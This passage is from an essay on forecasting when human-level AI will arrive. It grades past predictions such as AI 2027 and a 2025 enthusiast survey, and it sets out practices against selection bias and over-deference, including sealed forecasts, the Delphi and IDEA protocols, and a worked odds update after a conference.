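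The percentage depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged those, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. They were grading their own work, but they chose the method that gave the lowest figures because they thought it was a better indicator.

The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Its later revenue forecasts were much too low. Todd notes that in the scenario the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

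Another grade depends on a mistake in the original publication, which contained a wrongly drawn graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress ran at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario. Readers who trusted the graph got a forecast that was much too fast, although the model was nearly right.

These forecasters seem to have predicted events slightly too early. If progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, an event forecast for two years away takes two years and eight months. The same error matters more over longer periods, since an event forecast for 15 years away would take 20.

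### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a similar story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Clara Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen training runs costing over $100 million, a shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected the restrictions two years later than they came. He had also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant, with no effect on GDP growth.

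His main errors were about society and industry. He expected far more AI propaganda than he thinks there has been, and he expected American liberals and conservatives to be using entirely separate technology by 2026. He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, and he underestimated the number of chatbot users, predicting hundreds of millions instead of billions.

People know about this essay because it came true, so it is weaker evidence of Kokotajlo's foresight than those who cite it often assume. If 100 people had written such scenarios in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. Kokotajlo says that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. But he could explain how he reached his main predictions, by taking existing technology and repeatedly considering the obvious next step. *AI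 2027*, a second test of the same forecaster, was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out, so this kind of selection can't explain its fairly good score.

### A survey of people who expected AI soon

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. The organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. In outlook they were close to the guests at our forecaster's retreat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed how they did, together with the survey's organisers and the AI Futures Project:

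| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, with 1 as the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
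| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the results, with errors in both directions. These forecasters did better than the detached forecasters in the XPT, but they were forecasting one year ahead instead of about three, which is much easier.

The respondents also had some luck with timing. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and during that period OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The accurate median of 40% therefore depended on people who had seen o3's score. Before that news, even a group of enthusiasts had forecast far too little progress. The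 score that helped later respondents was public, so any outsider could have read it too.

Revenue was almost double their forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. Epoch estimates that the correct figure was $6.4 billion, but even if the companies' revenue had tripled from there, as the more optimistic respondents expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

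They made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to be about three times what it was. This could be a small case of selection neglect, though Epoch suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

The most informative comparison is between survey respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group made bolder benchmark forecasts for the next year but was slightly less accurate, by a margin that chance could explain. Both groups already followed AI closely and had found the survey through the same channels, so they probably differed less in their contact with the AI world than XPT experts and superforecasters did.

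Epoch also points out that people with long timelines may still forecast high benchmark scores. They may think the tests measure little of what HLMI requires. RE-Bench, for example, consists of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code. Two people could therefore make the same forecast for every row of the table and still have AGI medians decades apart.

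### How much one fast period can show

After a few years of rapid progress, anyone who leaned toward early forecasts looks accurate, whatever their reasons. A careful forecaster who thinks fast and slow progress equally likely will forecast something in between. She will lose on almost every question to a less careful forecaster who always predicts fast progress if the period is fast, and win on almost every question if it is slow. Asking a hundred questions instead of ten barely helps show which of them reasons better, because the pace of progress affects all the answers.

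Other periods have given different results. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts were confident, well informed and decades too early. More recently, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites 2023 findings that forecasters underpredicted progress on benchmarks and that experts did so even more.

Still, the recent record is evidence against the idea that contact with enthusiasts adds a large bias towards early dates. If it did, people in the AI world should have overshot on near-term questions. Company leaders and *AI 2027* did overshoot modestly, but the experts in the XPT and on the Institute's panel undershot, as did the survey respondents on revenue. Any push towards early dates was usually smaller than whatever was holding forecasts back. Enthusiasm may have more effect on forecasts of dates decades away, because there are no recent scores to correct them.

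We also can't tell from a good result why someone changed her mind. Suppose our forecaster had gone to a retreat in 2022 and raised her probability of Olympiad gold by 2025 from 2% to 9%, roughly the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Her score would have improved by the same amount whether a guest had explained why language models were about to improve at maths or she had just absorbed the mood at dinner. But updating the same way again would probably help her only if she had learned from the guest's explanation.

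### Right about direction, perhaps wrong about speed

Dan Williams (2026) draws a limited conclusion from this record in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He writes that many people who work on AI and AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, then quickly far surpass people at almost every mental task, and transform the world very soon after that. Each of these predictions includes the direction of change as well as its speed and scale.

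Williams thinks the enthusiasts are right about the direction of AI progress. He cites the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave an AI of winning Olympiad gold, the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, the year's results in mathematics, and METR's finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. He is more sceptical about speed and scale, because he thinks superintelligence may be uneven and less powerful than the enthusiasts expect, and may change society gradually. One of his reasons is that extraordinary changes are rare, so a claim that the largest and fastest one in history is a few years away needs very strong evidence.

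Assuming slow change is a sound starting point, but people who did so have recently underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Williams acknowledges that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts could also be right about speed, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Our forecaster expected human-level AI all along. She only changed her estimate of how soon it would arrive, from 20 years to 10, and that is the part of the enthusiasts' view that Williams thinks may be wrong.

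## Practices that reduce the bias

Our forecaster can't rerun her weekend to find out what caused the ten-year change, but she can prepare better for the next one. Nobody seems to have tested the practices below on AI timelines. Some are supported by research on forecasts about politics, company earnings and the Great Barrier Reef, whose accuracy researchers could soon check. Others are supported only by argument, but most of them take little effort.

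### Before the event

A forecaster should write down her forecast before she leaves home, because people who change their minds often misremember what they used to think. The note should include the exact wording of the milestone, the dates by which she thinks it has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of happening, and her probability for one fixed year.

A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median is 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard that median given as "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five. His own forecast, for AI that transforms the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from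 now.

Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be roughly this broad, because so many well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that hardly any of their peers could understand the question better than they do. This argument is weaker if some of those peers know much less than others, or are forecasting different milestones. But a broad distribution is still useful at a retreat, because if our forecaster already gives a 10% chance to AGI within four years, a guest who explains how that could happen is describing a possibility she has allowed for.

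She should also list the news that would change her forecast, and by how much. For example, she might decide to go from 30% to 40% if engineers tell her AI now runs their experiments unattended, and down to 20% if they say progress has slowed. If she can't think of anything that would lower her forecast, she probably isn't ready to learn from the weekend.

Finally, she should guess beforehand how many of the other guests will have short timelines. If she expects 80% and finds that 85% do, she learns almost nothing from the count. If only 50% do, she may have reason to move her forecast later, even though half the room expects AGI soon. All this takes perhaps an hour. The main risk is that she becomes attached to the forecast she wrote down, which is a reason to keep it private.

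Training in probability has the strongest experimental support of any way to prepare forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* highlights a 2016 study by Chang and colleagues, who analysed four years of the Good Judgment Project. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training on topics such as base rates (how often similar things have happened before), updating and common biases. In successive years, the trained forecasters' error scores were about 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% lower than those of untrained forecasters.

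Trained forecasters did best when they reported comparing the question with similar past cases, though they chose when to do so. This method is harder to apply to AGI because people disagree about which past cases are similar. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and worried experts chose very different ones.

### During the event

At the retreat, she should note each new fact or argument, who told her, and where that person got it. She can easily ask at dinner, "Where did you first come across that?" The notes help guard against correlation neglect. The Chatham House Rule would stop her from revealing her sources, but not from keeping private notes.

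She should also ask guests what they have seen that most people in the room haven't. An hour with an engineer whose experiment surprised him may teach her more than the rest of the weekend. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews what goes wrong in group discussion. People follow dominant members instead of knowledgeable ones, and talk about what everyone already knows while keeping their unique information to themselves.

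Someone whose social circle often discusses AI timelines can ask once a day who is absent and what they would have said. A similar reminder cut selection neglect by about half in Enke's experiment, but his participants could work out what was missing. Someone in a real discussion may have no idea what an absent economist or chip designer would say, though they can at least write down whom to ask later.

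For each entry in her notes, she should also consider whether she would have heard it if AGI were far off. For most entries, the answer will be between a clear yes and a clear no. People may speak less freely to someone who is taking notes, so she might do better to write them up at night.

### After the event

Back home, she should group her notes by the source of each point. Twenty conversations may rest on four or five sources. She can then read those sources herself to see whether the arguments still convince her without a likeable guest making them. This won't remove the selection effect, because the guests also chose which essays to recommend.

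She should then look for the best opposing case, preferably from someone who believes it. The guests will mostly raise sceptical objections they can already answer. She should do the same after a week with sceptical colleagues, or the practice will itself bias her towards later dates.

These checks take time, so she should wait a week or two before changing her forecast. When AI is progressing quickly, waiting much longer would mean planning around a forecast she has good reason to think is out of date.

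When a forecaster updates, she should log the date, the old and new probabilities, her reasons, and what would reverse the change. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled forecasters tended to restate their first forecast or make rare, large changes. The researchers add in Scientific American that people who received an hour of training later made smaller, more frequent updates.

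A jump from 30% to 60% in one weekend is therefore a warning sign, but it may still be correct. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who updated in small steps did better because their initial forecasts were better and needed less correction. If our forecaster's initial estimate was badly wrong, spreading the correction over six small updates would only leave her forecast inaccurate for longer.

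### How much to defer

The advice so far is mostly about her own impression. Forecasters disagree about how much weight her all-things-considered view should give to other people's opinions.

The case for deferring is that others have spent far more time on the question and may have better information. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) describes how its writer found this case so persuasive that they half-jokingly considered rolling a die to pick a forecaster to believe. The essay rejects that idea, partly because "there exists no neutral deferring". Deferring to superforecasters favours track records, while deferring to the heads of AI companies favours inside information. People who defer blindly also can't update when news arrives, because they don't know what their chosen expert's forecast is based on. The essay proposes learning the arguments well enough to defer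 with some understanding, since hardly anyone can work out a timeline from nothing.

Deference can also make a group less accurate even when it helps each member. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) tested this on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. For randomly selected companies, randomly selected users had to make a forecast before they could see anyone else's, and could then revise it. Users who saw other forecasts first were more accurate individually, but the average of their forecasts was less accurate because they put less weight on what only they knew.

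In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones in ten cases, less accurate in two and equally accurate in one. The most influential users were no more accurate than others, but their early errors tended to persist in the average. According to the Mendoza College of Business, where Da works, Estimize's average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see each other's estimates and 57% of the time when they could. The site began hiding other users' estimates in November 2015.

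Suppose three people's own evidence points to timelines of 8, 20 and 26 years, which average 18. They speak in turn, and the second and third each give equal weight to their own estimate and the average of those they have heard. They say 8, 14 and 18.5 years, which average 13.5. The first person's evidence now makes up 62.5% of the group average instead of about 33%, only because that person spoke first.

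A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by keeping two forecasts: her own impression, which she gives when someone is collecting opinions, and her all-things-considered view, which she uses to make decisions, such as whether to change career. She should say which one she is giving. The two will never be fully separate, because people forget where their impressions came from, as one respondent to Clarke's survey of forum users later realised.

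The loss from deference may also be smaller for AGI than for company earnings. An Estimize user may know something others don't because they work for the company or buy its products, whereas many people with opinions about AGI have read the same public evidence.

None of this settles how much weight a particular expert deserves. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* made a claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. Its author later wrote that a second version would either drop that claim or defend it more explicitly.

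### What organisers and survey teams can do

Organisers can prevent some of these problems more easily than their guests can. The simplest step, which takes five minutes, is to collect sealed forecasts before sending out any reading or starting the first session. If organisers want a public display, they can reveal the answers once everyone has voted. When pins are visible on a board and organisers have placed some of them, as at The Curve, no one can tell how many people reached their answer independently.

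Organisers should also invite people with a range of views. Sceptics have less reason to attend, so organisers may need to offer them a fee or a proper speaking slot. One sceptic among 50 believers may well stay quiet, so organisers who can't attract several could commission a written sceptical case instead.

Organisers who survey attendees about AI timelines should publish how many people they invited, how many came and how many answered each question. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate how much selection occurred at each stage. In a small group, organisers may have to leave out some details to protect people's privacy.

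Repeating the poll a few months later with the same wording would show which changes lasted. Including people who had wanted to attend but couldn't would make it much more informative, since everyone's forecasts may have changed in the meantime. Survey teams can similarly resurvey the same respondents and report who dropped out.

Organisers can borrow from the established Delphi method when they run the discussion. As Bolger and colleagues describe it, panellists answer a question anonymously. A facilitator sends back the group's mean or median, sometimes with people's reasons, and the panellists answer again. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much, and the facilitator then combines the final answers. Because nobody knows who said what, being famous gives a panellist no extra influence.

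*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of experiments, compared Delphi with averaging the answers of people who had no contact with each other. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. But the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and it found that laboratory versions often differ from the original design.

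The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more conversation. Participants study the question and privately give a best estimate with a lower and upper bound. They then see each other's answers, discuss the evidence and what the question means, and privately give a second estimate. The organisers average the second estimates, so participants don't have to agree.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this with 76 people randomly assigned to eight groups. They forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate, and six of the eight groups improved. The share of 80% intervals that contained the truth, which should be 80%, rose from 69% to 77% for the median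 group without the intervals getting wider.

Some of the largest individual improvements came from clarifying what a question meant, which would be just as useful for questions about AGI. Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so organisers would do better to average a group's estimates than to look for its best member.

The groups' gains were small, though, and 18 of the 76 participants dropped out before the second round. Every group held a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. At a retreat, IDEA would require a short form on Friday, an hour or two of discussion on Saturday and another form on Sunday.

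### From 30% to 60% after a conference

Suppose our forecaster tries all this at her next event, a conference. Beforehand, she gives a 30% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by 2035. On the way home she feels like saying 60%. That would raise her odds from 3 to 7 to 3 to 2, a factor of 3.5. To justify it, what she learned would have to be 3.5 times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't. She goes through her notes and gives each reason a factor:

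| What moved her | What she finds when she checks | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system completed a research task that she chose herself | It could have failed, though its developers had picked the general subject | 1.5 |
| Six people told her that AI is speeding up AI research | All six were relying on one report, which was new to her and looks sound | 1.5, counted once |
| 85% of attendees expect HLMI by 2035 | She had predicted 80% | 1 |
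| A friend has left his job to work on AI safety, and the mood was tense | Both could easily have happened if HLMI were far off | 1 |
| A sceptic she phoned afterwards had a good objection | The tasks in the demonstration and the report were easy to check, unlike much human work | 0.8 |

The demonstration and the report partly reflect the same recent progress, so she lowers their combined factor from 2.25 to 2. Multiplying by 0.8 for the sceptic's objection gives 1.6. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.69, a probability of 41%. If she had treated the six people as independent sources, they alone would have raised her probability to 83%.

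She can check whether six people relied on the same report, but every factor in the table is a judgement, and so is the allowance for overlap. Her estimate should be 51% if the demonstration and the report together deserve a factor of 3, and 31% if they deserve only 1.3. She can defend an estimate of 41%, but she can't claim that it is accurate to within a few points.

She could have reached 45% with far less work by splitting the difference between 30% and 60%, but then she wouldn't know how far to move if the report turned out to be wrong. With the table, she can remove the report and go to 34%.

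Her own impression is now 41%. Suppose a panel of outsiders puts the chance at 25%, and a group of specialists with a good recent record puts it at 65%. If she takes the geometric mean of her odds and the panel's, she gets 32%. Doing the same with the specialists' odds gives 53%. If she combines all three, giving her own view half the weight and each group a quarter, she gets 42%.

She chooses the last of these because she can't think of a good reason to ignore either group. This is another judgement that affects the answer about as much as anything in the table. She also has to remember that some of the specialists may have written the report she has already counted. She records an all-things-considered view of 42% and tells people "about 40%".

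### Correcting too much

A forecaster who has learned about these biases may be tempted to take a shortcut, adding ten years to any date that comes from an enthusiast. This is a bias too. If the guests would have been just as excited whether or not HLMI was near, their excitement is no evidence either way. Ignoring it completely would leave our forecaster at her original 30%. If she came home at 25% because everyone had seemed so keen, she would be treating their enthusiasm as evidence against them. (A room that turned out less convinced than she had predicted would be a better reason to go down.)

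Adjusting forecasts towards slower progress to correct for the bias would have made most of them less accurate in 2025. In the survey described in the previous section, people who mostly expected AI soon forecast progress to the end of that year. Halving every change they predicted would have increased the error on all five benchmarks and on revenue, and reduced it only on public concern about technology. In 2026, models passed even some forecasts that had been higher than most, so adjusting those forecasts towards slower progress would also have increased the error.

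In other cases a discount would have helped. Herbert Simon's 1957 predictions needed a very large one, while the scenario *AI 2027* needed only a small one, which its authors estimated by comparing its predictions with results. Such a comparison is a much better basis for a discount than how excited the forecasters sounded. Our forecaster can do the same with the people she met by asking them for predictions about the next year and checking how they turn out.
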